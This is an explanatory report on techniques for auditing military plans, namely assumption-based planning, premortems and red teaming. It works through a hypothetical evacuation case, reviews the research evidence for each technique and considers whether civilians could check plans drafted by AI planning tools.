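# Red Teaming and Assumption-Based Planning as Tools for Auditing Military Plans

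## What is there to check in a military plan, and who checks it?

In a military plan, a staff sets out how a force will reach an objective, with which troops and equipment, and in what order. Any sizable plan relies on claims that nobody can yet confirm, which planners call assumptions. For example, a plan may assume that an ally will open its ports, that the enemy will need two weeks to react, or that the fuel will arrive. Armed forces have developed structured techniques for finding doubtful assumptions and other weak points before anyone carries out the plan. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government, developed assumption-based planning, a method for identifying the assumptions a plan depends on and deciding what to do if they fail. In a premortem, reviewers suppose that the plan has failed and explain why. The US Army at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas,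 and the UK Ministry of Defence teach red teaming, in which a group challenges the reasoning behind a plan.

Red teaming and assumption-based planning developed around plans that officers wrote. A staff can now also use an AI planning tool, which is software that drafts, compares or revises courses of action. A course of action is one candidate way of carrying out a military task, which a commander can choose or reject. Typically an officer enters the mission, the terrain, the forces on each side and the commander's guidance, and a language model returns one or more courses of action within minutes. The officer can then accept them, edit them or send them back. Tests have found faults in such drafts, so somebody has to check them, but few officers have time to do it. Civilians may lack operational expertise, the working knowledge of what forces can do and how long it takes them. Whether they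 could still do part of the checking depends on what a plan contains and what checking it already gets.

### The parts of a plan

In a hypothetical case, a government's objective is to evacuate 6,000 of its citizens within ten days from a coastal city as a civil war approaches. The staff then collects facts, meaning statements about the present that it has confirmed, such as the length of the city's runway. One example in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a primer for planners, is that the United States has a status of forces agreement (a treaty on the legal position of its troops) with the country in question. The primer advises leaving out any fact that the commander and the planning group already know. This keeps briefings short, but an outsider who reads the plan later may miss something that everyone involved took for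 granted.

The staff makes an assumption when it lacks a fact and cannot wait to learn it. In the invented case, it assumes that a neighbouring state will let transport aircraft cross its airspace. It sketches several courses of action: fly people out, ship them out, or drive them to the border. If the commander chooses to fly, the plan names the forces, say four aircraft with 90 seats each and an infantry company to guard the airfield, and sets a timetable of two round trips per aircraft per day. That moves 720 people a day and completes the evacuation on the ninth day, with one day to spare. Finally, the plan includes alternatives, which planners call branches, such as using ferries if shelling closes the runway.

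The word "branch" can also refer to an entire contingency plan. The Department of Defense instruction *Plan Review and Approval Process* (2020) defines a contingency plan as a branch of a campaign plan, which covers a series of related operations. Under this definition, planners prepare contingency plans outside a crisis for a hypothetical threat, catastrophe or mission. Most of what the public calls "war plans" are contingency plans.

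The order in which a staff produces these parts matters to anyone who checks them. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning* (2026), the syllabus of a course for mid-career US officers, divides the Air Force's planning process into seven steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and the writing of orders. In US practice, staffs set out facts and assumptions during mission analysis, before they develop any course of action. An assumption made at that stage can carry into every option, and comparing the options will not expose it because they all share it.

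Some assumptions come from outside the planning staff. Under the 2020 instruction, the Pentagon's civilian policy office prepares written planning guidance at least every two years for the President to approve. This guidance contains "policy and strategic assumptions", including the role allies will play. The commander's staff adds its own assumptions to the plan. A reviewer who doubts an assumption needs to know who made it, because a planner has little freedom to drop one that the President has approved.

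### The tests in US doctrine

*Joint Planning* (Joint Publication 5-0), the main US text on planning, defines an assumption as something the staff supposes about the present or the future and treats as true because it lacks the facts. As Small Wars Journal quotes it, an assumption must be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue". Writers often count realism as part of being logical, and so ask only whether the assumption is logical and whether planning needs it.

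The test of need is more clear-cut than the test of logic and realism, which depends on whether experienced people find the claim plausible. If the staff in the evacuation case could finish its plan without deciding whether the neighbour will open its airspace, the assumption is unnecessary and should go. The test of need also guards against the common temptation to assume a difficulty away. A staff may not suppose that the rebels will stay quiet merely because that makes the timetable work. An assumption can pass all of these tests and still ruin the plan if it proves false. Assuming the neighbour's consent is logical, realistic and necessary, but the tests do not show how much of the plan would collapse without that consent, which is the question assumption-based planning starts from.

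For courses of action, the 2020 edition of Joint Publication 5-0 has five screening tests, which a staff applies before it spends time on detailed comparison:

- Adequate: it would accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance.
- Feasible: the force can do it with the time, space and resources available.
- Acceptable: the gain is worth the cost and the risk.
- Distinguishable: it differs enough from the other courses of action to give the commander a real choice.
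- Complete: it answers who, what, when, where, why and how.

Checking feasibility and acceptability requires military judgement, and acceptability also requires political judgement. A careful reader with no military background can partly check completeness and distinguishability, for example by noticing that three versions of the airlift that differ only in the hour of the first flight are one course of action. A course of action can also pass every test only because of an assumption, as when the airlift is judged feasible on the assumption that the airspace will be open.

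These tests guide a commander but do not bind him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*, the official page for planning doctrine, describes joint doctrine as official advice and adds that the commander's judgement is paramount in all situations. The page is public, but according to a doctrine chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025), only holders of a Common Access Card, the identity card of US defence personnel, can access current joint publications online. A civilian without the card works from older editions and quotations, and the wording of the tests may have changed in the edition of Joint Publication 5-0 dated 1 July 2025, which the Air Command and Staff College uses.

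### How US civilians review plans

Civilians in the Pentagon have reviewed war plans for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), Congress created the post of Under Secretary of Defense for Policy in 1978 and first gave it specific duties in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, including guiding and reviewing the contingency plans made by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. Congress wanted stronger civilian authority in the department and more attention to contingency planning. The President must appoint the Under Secretary "from civilian life".

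The reviews were meetings held at set points while a plan was still being developed, which the Pentagon calls in-progress reviews. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Management and Review of Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP)-Tasked Plans* (2011) set out four, one each on the mission and assumptions, the concept, the final plan, and later assessments of the approved plan. At the first, the commander had to present the planning assumptions for approval. Every briefing was to cover risk, including the consequences if assumptions proved false. A significant change in the assumptions, the enemy's intent or an alliance called for an immediate new review. The instruction also discouraged commands from settling two assessments in a row on paper, on the grounds that this "stifles robust discussion of plans".

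The Department of Defense reorganised the process in a November 2020 instruction. A contingency plan now typically passes through three stages, each with one or more meetings or exchanges of letters. Two lower levels of the policy office each review the plan before it reaches the Secretary of Defense.

| Stage | What civilian and military leaders settle | What the reviewers consider | Nearest review of 2011 |
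|---|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | What the problem is and what would count as success | The proposed mission, the threat and its likely courses of action, facts and assumptions, possible approaches | Assumptions |
| Concept approval | Which course of action to develop, and at what risk | The courses of action considered, the decisions left to the President and the Secretary, a first estimate of forces, logistics and transport | Concept |
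| Plan approval | Whether the plan is ready | Risks and remedies, escalation, supply and transport under enemy action, conflicts with other plans, military advice | Final plan |

At the end, the Under Secretary recommends that the Secretary approve the plan, approve it on condition of specified changes, or have it revised to include new guidance and then review it again. The policy office records the Secretary's reviews in a memorandum and follows up on the decisions.

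The instruction gives an open-ended list of eight criteria for these reviews. Six concern fit with what superiors have already decided, including national guidance and objectives, the end-states the plan must reach, policy, the Secretary's tolerance for risk, approved assumptions and restrictions, and other plans. The other two concern the plan's basis in threat and resource information and whether the transport is feasible. A plan therefore meets the criterion on assumptions by using the approved ones, whether or not they are sound. At concept approval, the Secretary validates that the course of action rests on "reasonable assumptions", but the instruction contains no method for deciding which assumptions are reasonable. The techniques in this report could provide one.

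The policy calls for both "independent civilian official analysis" of plans and their supporting data, and advice from the Chairman, the service chiefs and the commanders on feasibility and risk. The Secretary's approval confirms that the plan follows policy guidance and carries an acceptable level of risk, but does not confirm that the plan will work.

Some details may be out of date. The department has since taken the name Department of War, and public documents don't make clear whether the 2020 instruction still stands unchanged. The reviews continue, and according to the department's web page *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Plans and Posture*, the tasks of the civilian office in charge include scheduling, analysing and recording in-progress reviews of campaign and contingency plans.

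This arrangement is somewhat encouraging for wider civilian auditing because it shows that people outside the chain of command can question a plan's assumptions early and make a commander answer. But these civilians are officials with high security clearances and officers on hand to help them, and the Department of Defense restricts plans to people with a "mission-critical role" in producing, approving or executing them. The process also covers only the large plans of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as transport. The Under Secretary does not review a brigade's plan for the coming week, which an AI planning tool might well draft.

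### Three meanings of "red team"

In a wargame, the red team plays the enemy. Its members decide what the adversary would do next, and they try to win.

In computer security, a red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. AI companies have adopted the term for people who try to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting it to give dangerous instructions.

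Fort Leavenworth and the UK Ministry of Defence use "red teaming" in a broader sense, centred on a group that challenges the reasoning behind a plan. From here on, "red team" means such a group. It may imagine the enemy's view, but it does not have to play the enemy or defeat anyone. It also differs from a devil's advocate, who is a single person assigned to argue against a proposal regardless of his or her own beliefs.

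With AI planning tools, "red teaming" can mean testing the software or testing the plans it produces. "Red teaming the tool" usually refers to attacks on the software, but a tool could withstand every attack and still produce an evacuation plan that depends on one neighbour's goodwill.

### Auditing, checking details and wargaming

An audit here means that people who did not write the plan check whether its assumptions, arithmetic and reasoning hold. In the evacuation case, someone auditing the assumptions would pick out the open airspace and ask how the ten days would change if the neighbour refused access. They would also notice that the ferries are the fallback if the runway closes, but that nobody has said how soon they could arrive.

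An audit should check a plan's details, including its arithmetic, since anyone can confirm that four 90-seat aircraft making two trips a day can carry 720 people. Judging whether those aircraft can make two trips a day from a damaged airfield, with frightened families to search and seat, takes operational expertise or good reference data. Details and assumptions need separate checks, because a plan can fail when its main assumption is false even if every such detail is right, and a plan with sound assumptions may still assign aircraft to a runway too short for them.

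A wargame tests the plan against an opponent who makes choices. It may show that the rebels' best answer to an airlift is to shell the runway on the third day, which neither a list of assumptions nor a calculator would have revealed. Staffs routinely wargame their courses of action before comparing them. But whoever writes the scenario has to fix some things in advance. If the neighbour's airspace is open in the scenario, it stays open throughout the game, and the players can test the airlift without asking whether the aircraft would get there.

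## How does assumption-based planning find what a plan depends on?

A reviewer using assumption-based planning takes a finished plan, identifies the unconfirmed claims it relies on, and asks which of them could prove false while the plan is in force. In the evacuation case, the reviewer would begin with the plan's reliance on the neighbour's airspace, which a wargame can leave untested. The rest of the method covers early warnings and precautions.

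### Why RAND built a method for testing existing plans

In an exercise called Army 21, the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command tried to work out how the Army might have to fight up to 30 years ahead. Its planners at first extrapolated current trends into a most likely future and planned for that. James Dewar and Morlie Hammer Levin of RAND began work on an alternative in 1987, as Dewar recalls in *Assumption-Based Planning*, his 2002 book on the method. Two years later the Berlin Wall fell, and Army planners soon lost the enemy they had built most of their plans around.

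Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) explain in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a RAND report with the same title as the later book, that extrapolation works when the most likely future has perhaps an even chance or better of coming about. In unsettled times, or over several decades, even the most likely future may have a much smaller chance, and an army that prepares for it will probably have prepared for the wrong one. The RAND team therefore started from the assumptions behind the existing plan, which planners could know.

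A staff cannot use the method to write a plan from scratch, because it deliberately leaves out the future in which every assumption holds. Dewar explains in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool* (2002), the last chapter of his book, that this future is more likely to distract from the uncertainties than to help people think about them.

The plan also has to contain real choices. Dewar and colleagues learned this when they tried the method on an early version of the Army Modernization Memorandum, a ranked list of equipment improvements that did not account for cost. The list covered almost anything that could happen, so it depended on no particular future, and the assumptions the team extracted were too general to be useful. The Army later cut the list to fit a budget, which meant giving some dangers priority over others, and the team then judged the memorandum ready for the method.

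### The five steps and their order

The 1993 report divides the work into five steps:

1. Identify the load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would force significant changes in the plan.
2. Identify which of them are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
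4. Define shaping actions, which the organisation takes to make an assumption hold, or to make it fail where that is the better outcome.
5. Define hedging actions, which the organisation takes now to prepare for an assumption's failure.

The first two steps must be done in order. The staff can then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions in any order or all at once, since each requires only a vulnerable assumption and a way it could fail. Hedging is the most laborious step because the staff must also replan for a world where the assumption has already failed.

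A staff can also stop before completing every step. Dewar and colleagues suggest that a leader with a strong vision may need only the assumptions and their vulnerabilities. They also see some value in a list of assumptions alone, as a way of understanding an organisation.

### What counts as an assumption

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. Their definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is well founded. One of their examples, that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks, looks like a fact, but somebody must have estimated the number indirectly. They expected the worst disruption to come from judgements that an organisation had come to treat as facts. A staff that follows the Small Wars Journal primer's advice to leave out familiar facts may therefore remove the claims the RAND team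 most wanted to examine. *A taxonomy of assumptions*, a chapter of the 2002 book, uses a narrower definition that covers only judgements and evaluations about the future.

Planners state explicit assumptions and rely on implicit ones without stating them. The 1993 report divides each kind in two:

| Type | How it enters the plan | Example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, directed | A higher authority tells the planners to assume it | NATO will still exist in 15 years |
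| Explicit, elected | The planners choose to assume it | No major nuclear exchange will occur in the planning period |
| Implicit, unrecognized | The planners do not notice that they rely on it | The United States will at least match any enemy in long-range weapons |
| Implicit, suppressed | The planners leave it unsaid | There will still be a separate Army in 15 years |

The President's planning guidance contains directed assumptions. Suppressed assumptions can be awkward to raise, because an army is unlikely to want to circulate a discussion of its own abolition. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether such assumptions should stay suppressed, but they recommend examining them occasionally, in private if necessary.

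### Twenty-three assumptions in AirLand Battle-Future

For Army 21, the RAND team examined AirLand Battle-Future, a draft concept for how the Army would fight up to 15 years ahead, developed by a group at the Combined Arms Center at Fort Leavenworth. The team chose it because events in Eastern Europe had made the Army's 1986 field manual, which the concept was meant to replace, out of date. The team read the relevant documents up to its cutoff of September 1990 and extracted about two dozen assumptions. It then discussed them with the concept's writers until both sides agreed on a list of 23, 15 of them explicit and eight implicit.

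The list included the assumptions that the Army would operate jointly with the other services, that it would not keep large forces stationed in the areas where conflict was most likely, and that opposing forces would be intermingled on the battlefield. The team focused mainly on claims about the world outside the Army's control. In *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, an engineering paper that compares several such methods, Iley and Bil (2015) note that this focus excludes how planners hope the plan itself will perform. In the evacuation case, it would exclude the assumption of two trips a day.

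To find the load-bearing assumptions, a reviewer supposes the opposite of each one and asks whether the plan would have to change significantly. "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" was not load-bearing. The Army had spent much effort and money preparing to fight alongside allies, but it would still operate the same way if it had to fight alone on some occasion. "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" was load-bearing, because without effective weapons the Army could not create the conditions for a decisive engagement, which would seriously undermine the concept.

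Different plans depend on different assumptions. The evacuation doesn't need long-range weapons, but it does need a neighbouring country to keep its airspace open. If the neighbour refused access and the longer route left time for only one trip per aircraft per day, the airlift would move 360 people a day and finish on the seventeenth day instead of the ninth, missing the ten-day deadline. The assumption of open airspace is therefore load-bearing. The 1993 report calls such assumptions "important" and warns that the word does not have its usual meaning there. Dewar replaced it with "load-bearing" in 2002.

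Dewar and colleagues published nine of the 23 assumptions as a sample, and in retrospect they considered only the implicit ones of these arguably important. This is weak evidence because they give no count for the full list, but it suggests that someone who checks only the assumptions a staff has written down may miss the ones that matter most.

Implicit assumptions are also the hardest to establish. The planners may deny that they made them, and the reviewer has to build a case from the documents. For the long-range weapons, this meant noting where the concept relied on them, how it would suffer if they failed, and that it contained no discussion of what to do in that event. Dewar and colleagues write that such an argument usually requires detailed knowledge of the plan or of the organisation's operations. They also recommend looking at speeches, testimony, earlier studies and what people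 say in meetings. They considered it ideal to have access to both the documents and the people who wrote them. A civilian who receives only the plan will have less evidence.

### Searching the text

Ideally, a planner states which expectation about the world justifies each action. Where that link is missing, a reviewer can work backwards from the action to the assumption behind it. Dewar and colleagues found that statements choosing one thing over another revealed more than statements about quality. An army that decides to "stress offensive operations" is giving something else up, so a reviewer can ask what kind of future would make that the right decision. The aim of producing the highest-quality soldiers reveals little, since every army wants good soldiers. It would reveal more if the planners were choosing a few excellent soldiers over many mediocre ones.

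Dewar's 2002 book has about twenty pages of techniques for finding a plan's assumptions. In one, the reader separates the plan into actions and assumptions about the future, then tries to connect the two. Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), an unsigned summary of the book, also recommends searching for the words "will" and "must". "Will" often marks a forecast that the planners have stopped questioning. "Must" marks an action they consider unavoidable, which may depend on a belief about what their organisation can do. An expensive action with no stated reason can also point to a hidden assumption. If a company builds a factory without forecasting higher demand, its managers may hold an unwritten belief that spare capacity will scare off competitors.

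Lessonist goes too far in calling every "will" a load-bearing assumption. The claim that the Army will fight alongside other nations contains the word but failed the test for a load-bearing assumption. Military plans also use "will" to give instructions. "The infantry company will guard the airfield" is an order, whereas "the neighbouring state will open its airspace" is a forecast. A search for the word therefore finds only candidates, and the reviewer still has to test each one by supposing the opposite. Someone without military training can make such a list, but it will miss any assumption that nobody wrote down.

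Actions without a stated reason can reveal an assumption the plan depends on. Suppose the evacuation plan sends interpreters to the land border although everyone is due to leave by air. Asking why may show that someone on the staff already doubts the runway will stay open.

A plan can also introduce assumptions that were not part of the original problem. Dewar describes a company that responds to a cheaper rival by rebuilding its factory in a new way. The project stretches the company's finances, so it depends on interest rates staying stable for three years, an assumption that nobody studying the rival would have thought to list.

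Other people can help planners find assumptions. The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning*, a newsletter article on the method, relays Dewar's advice to open interviews by asking for general impressions of the plan, so that people who need to complain can do so first. Dewar himself recommends showing the finished list to a newcomer and telling them that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. The newcomer may then add something that seemed too obvious to mention, and he reports that some of the most critical implicit assumptions were found this way.

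### Which assumptions could fail

Almost any assumption could fail over a long enough period, so the reviewer needs a planning horizon, the length of time the plan covers. It was 25 to 30 years for Army 21 and would be ten days for the evacuation. The reviewer then looks for changes that are plausible within that time, whether or not they are likely. For decades the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or public opinion at home forced a withdrawal. It actually failed because the threat disappeared, which would not have seemed the most plausible cause.

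The RAND team collected plausible changes using a version of the Delphi process, a RAND technique for gathering experts' opinions without letting a dominant member sway the group. Participants had to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. They then had to guess the Army's roles, missions and way of fighting. Before answering, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, none of which could depend on the answer to another.

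Sixteen people working at RAND, nearly half of them active-duty officers, began the exercise, and fourteen completed it. In the first round they wrote their questions independently. In the second they saw everyone's questions and wrote a new set, and in the third they ranked their own questions and explained how each one related to the way the Army fights. The team wanted to know which changes the experts considered worth asking about, so the answers didn't matter. The Lateral Lens notes that Dewar later named this the Rip Van Winkle technique, after the story of a man who sleeps for twenty years.

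The team then compared the questions with the 23 assumptions and took four pairs forward:

| Assumption | Question that pointed to a way it could fail |
|---|---|
| The Army will continue to play a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have a military force that could threaten the United States or its policy? |
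| AirLand Battle-Future will cover most Army operations | Did the Army take on more domestic missions? |
| US long-range weapons will be militarily effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport technology? |

Dewar and colleagues had no systematic procedure for this matching and called it a creative process. They thought knowledge of the organisation was crucial for finding its assumptions, but that outsiders were almost better for imagining what could break them. This gives civilians a larger role than one might expect in a method developed for an army.

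If the list becomes too long, the reviewer can drop the items with the lowest risk, which the report treats roughly as importance multiplied by probability. The report advises doing this reluctantly and only with the leadership's agreement. During the Cold War, for example, a planner trimming the Army's list might well have removed the disappearance of the Soviet threat because it seemed so unlikely.

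### Signposts, shaping and hedging in Army 21

The Training and Doctrine Command held a three-day workshop where groups developed an imaginary world around each of the four failed assumptions. In one world, the spread of new technology had made US long-range weapons ineffective. In another, the United Nations had become the main peacekeeper and the Army had lost its leading role in global stability.

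The groups found good signposts for the weapons' failure. A foreign country would have to demonstrate technology to counter precision guidance or stealth and then equip its forces with it. The usual delay between these events gave the groups a rough schedule for when the assumption would weaken. A war in which the weapons failed would be another sign, but it might come too late. Dewar and colleagues cite the surprise caused by anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War as a reason to take some hedging actions immediately.

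Signposts for the United Nations' rise were much harder to define. A single UN intervention in place of the United States would prove little, and even three in the next four conflicts would leave room for doubt. The participants found no single event that would settle the matter, so somebody would have to weigh the evidence for and against. A good signpost should also be hard to fake. In the evacuation case, the neighbour could easily give a friendly assurance it does not mean, so its refusal to let one aircraft through would be a clearer sign. The planners then have to decide who will watch for the signposts. Intelligence agencies are often better placed to track foreign weapons than the people who write doctrine are.

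The main shaping action for the weapons was to spend enough on research to protect US precision guidance and stealth from countermeasures. Dewar and colleagues admit that this may look obvious, but argue that the method connected a particular research budget to the soundness of the Army's doctrine. The Army had little control over the rise of the United Nations, but the group working on that world judged it better than the existing one and proposed actions to bring it about. An organisation can therefore use shaping to break one of its own assumptions.

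To find hedging actions, the same group redesigned the Army for its new role. It proposed a combat force of three to five divisions for use abroad, a large reserve for domestic assistance and training, and part of the active force to train the National Guard and Reserves. Officers would rotate among the three. The hedging actions were whatever the Army would have to start now to keep that reorganisation possible. In a premortem, by comparison, nobody tells the reviewers which assumption has failed.

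No organisation can take every action on such a list, so the planner must decide which ones to consider now. An action can wait if there will be warning that the assumption is failing and the warning will leave enough time to carry the action out. Without warning, it can wait only if the organisation could carry it out quickly enough after the failure. Suppose ferries need four days to reach the coastal city and the neighbour could close its airspace overnight. A staff that waited would lose four of its ten days, so it should consider chartering the ferries at once.

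Hedging can also undermine shaping. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand your ground and look fierce, and hedging by backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. If the staff charters ferries publicly while diplomats are pressing the neighbour for access, the neighbour may conclude that refusing would do little harm. In such cases, the report advises preparing in secret or waiting until the shaping has clearly begun to fail.

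### When several assumptions fail together

The method deals with one failure at a time because there are too many combinations to plan for. If a plan's assumptions could fail in M ways, there are 2^M − 1 possible combinations of failures, so ten ways produce 1,023, far more than a staff could imagine and replan for. Dewar and colleagues tell planners to examine the ten single failures and to add a combination only where someone can clearly show that it needs special attention.

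In Scenario Plus' *Book Review*, Ian Alexander praises Dewar's book but objects that examining assumptions one at a time is not enough for complex safety-critical systems. Engineers dealt with the easy paths to failure in such systems long ago, and a serious accident now takes five or more causes. Military plans are seldom that refined, but his objection still applies to them because one event can break several assumptions. A rebel advance might close the runway and frighten the neighbouring country into shutting its airspace. A reviewer can find some of these cases by asking which assumptions could fail from the same cause, without going through every combination.

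RAND later developed robust decision making, in which analysts use a computer to examine combinations on a large scale. They build a model of how a plan performs, run it under hundreds or thousands of sets of conditions, and look for those in which the plan does badly. They can then revise the plan and run the model again. RAND lists a study that used this approach to look for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. For the evacuation, analysts could vary the loading time, the number of aircraft out of service and the day on which the runway closes. But the model covers only the uncertainties that analysts put into it, so it would not test a closure of the airspace if nobody had thought of one. Assumption-based planning needs no model, and a staff could use it first to decide what the model should contain.

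### How far the method can be trusted

No reviewer can know that a list of assumptions is complete. Dewar and colleagues concede this and expect the list to improve as planners repeat the exercise over several planning cycles. That is reasonable for a plan that an army revises every few years, but a brigade that will carry out its plan next week has only one chance to list its assumptions.

RAND also considered the method more useful the higher planners were in the organisation and the further ahead they looked. Lower headquarters usually receive their goals from above and are uncertain mainly about how to reach them. Dewar later wrote that the method applies to any plan, since every plan contains assumptions, although he thought it would add little in a fairly stable world. An AI planning tool may often draft plans for lower headquarters, where RAND expected the method to be least useful.

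Iley and Bil found that the method has no scheduled review once planning is over and no explicit step for identifying why an assumption might fail. The complaint about causes seems overstated, because the 1993 report tells planners to record the different ways in which each assumption could fail. The complaint about reviews is fairer, because signposts give people something to watch, but none of the five steps includes setting a date for reviewing the whole list of assumptions.

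The evidence that the method improves plans is weak, and RAND did not claim otherwise. Dewar and colleagues wrote that no short-term test could prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan for years would not prove it either unless a competing plan ran in parallel. They proposed asking instead whether planners found the method useful, and they judged it a success because Army doctrine and personnel planners had used it. But the developers were judging their own method, and planners can find a method useful even if it does not improve their plans.

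Dewar later reported that a typical application uncovers at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. In his account, the discovery that proposed Army doctrine relied on a lead in long-range weapons prompted the Army to address its importance explicitly. He dates the discovery to 1987, but the documents in the 1993 account date from as late as September 1990, so he may have merged two stages of the work. The United States kept its lead, so nobody learned whether the revised doctrine would have coped better with losing it.

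In Dewar's other case, in late 2000, his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The planning head was taken aback but agreed that it would be prudent to think through a couple of downturns. The market fell before the company had finished doing so, and Dewar judged that it was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised.

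## What is a premortem, and what have experiments shown?

In a premortem, reviewers start from an imagined failure and trace it back to its causes, which is the reverse of assumption-based planning. The American psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise for project teams, and it takes minutes rather than days. Researchers have tested it in controlled experiments.

The experiments measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse: less confidence in a plan, more reasons listed for why it could fail, and a better plan carried out with fewer errors. A staff could finish a premortem on the evacuation worried and with 30 reasons for failure, but the exercise won't have helped the 6,000 people waiting to leave if the staff then flies the evacuation as originally planned.

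### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the exercise as the hypothetical opposite of a postmortem, in which doctors find out why a patient died. It takes place at the start of a project, when the team can still change the plan:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
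4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the group has a record of every reason.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein now runs a premortem in less than half an hour, according to McDermott (2023), who attended a class he taught in 2022. The leader pretends to see the failure in a crystal ball, and people then write for two minutes.

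In the evacuation case, the leader might announce that it is the eleventh day and 2,000 people are still in the city. One officer writes that the neighbour closed its airspace. Another writes that families refused to board without relatives who had no papers, so aircraft left half empty. A third writes that the crews reached their flying-hour limit. A reviewer using RAND's method would also find the airspace assumption, but might miss the problems with boarding and flying hours, which arise inside the operation.

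Klein gives two cases from practice. One team was preparing software to bring new algorithms to military air-campaign planners. A member who had stayed silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would not easily fit on some laptops in the field, so it would run for hours when users needed quick results. The developers already had a faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. In the other case, a senior executive attributed a research project's imagined failure to a lack of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits during the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the manager quickly revised the plan.

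In both cases, somebody in the room already knew the decisive fact, and the exercise got them to share it. Civilians reviewing a military plan would know fewer such facts. They may never have seen the laptops, for example. Klein also chose both cases himself, for an article recommending his own technique.

### Why it might work

Klein and other advocates offer two explanations. The first is that treating the failure as certain keeps people searching for its causes, whereas someone asked whether a plan might fail can answer that it probably won't and stop there. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for imagining that a future event has already happened.

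The other explanation is that a premortem makes it safe to disagree. According to McKinsey Quarterly, a team is usually at its most harmonious when a project starts, and a member who raises problems then can seem obstructive or disloyal. People often hold back even when the leader asks for honest criticism. A premortem requires everyone to find faults, so a person who stays silent is failing to cooperate. A devil's advocate, by contrast, criticises alone.

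Klein demonstrated the problem in his 2022 class. He gave participants time to read the workshop's agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away to herself.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn of a risk that a company's project team may not face: the results of a government premortem, or even the news that one took place, could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. This protects the participants, but an audit usually needs a record so that someone can later check whether the planners dealt with each objection. Miller and Rosenblum also warn that some participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk.

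The experiments provide more evidence about certainty than about whether people feel safe criticising a plan. Students who assess a stranger's plan for a researcher have little to lose by criticising it, so their results cannot show whether a premortem would lead a captain to speak more freely in front of a colonel.

### The claim of a 30 per cent gain

Klein wrote that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington had found in 1989 that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", a figure that advocates often cite. This would mean that people who imagine a failure become better at predicting its real causes.

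In *The premortem*, Collins compares Klein's sentence with the 1989 study, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The three researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results do not support the word "correctly" in Klein's sentence.

Suppose an officer gives ten reasons when asked to consider how the evacuation might fail, and 13 when asked to imagine that it has failed. That is a gain of 30 per cent by the 1989 measure. The gain would be the same whether the three extra reasons included the closure of the airspace or were three more kinds of bad weather. To find out whether the officer had become better at identifying the correct causes, a researcher would need to compare both lists with what actually went wrong.

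The stronger version of the claim has spread beyond project management. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) recommends the premortem to software designers and cites Klein and the 1989 study for a 30 per cent increase in the ability to identify reasons for future outcomes. This wording omits "correctly" but still presents a longer list of reasons as a greater ability to identify them.

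### Effects on confidence

The best-supported finding is that a premortem makes people less confident in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. The comparison with cons alone is the most useful because both groups looked for faults, but only the premortem group had to treat the failure as certain.

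The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. This recovery doesn't show whether the solutions were good enough to justify it or whether the students had talked themselves into trusting a plan with poor, untested fixes.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, tested whether imagining any definite future would have the same effect. Its 53 student participants read a university's instruction to change their email passwords within five days of a possible security breach. The premortem group imagined that this plan had failed completely, a second group imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the premortem group, with a standardised difference of 0.81 (0.8 conventionally counts as large). Only this group differed from the one that did the unrelated task, so the result did not come merely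 from increased confidence among those who imagined success.

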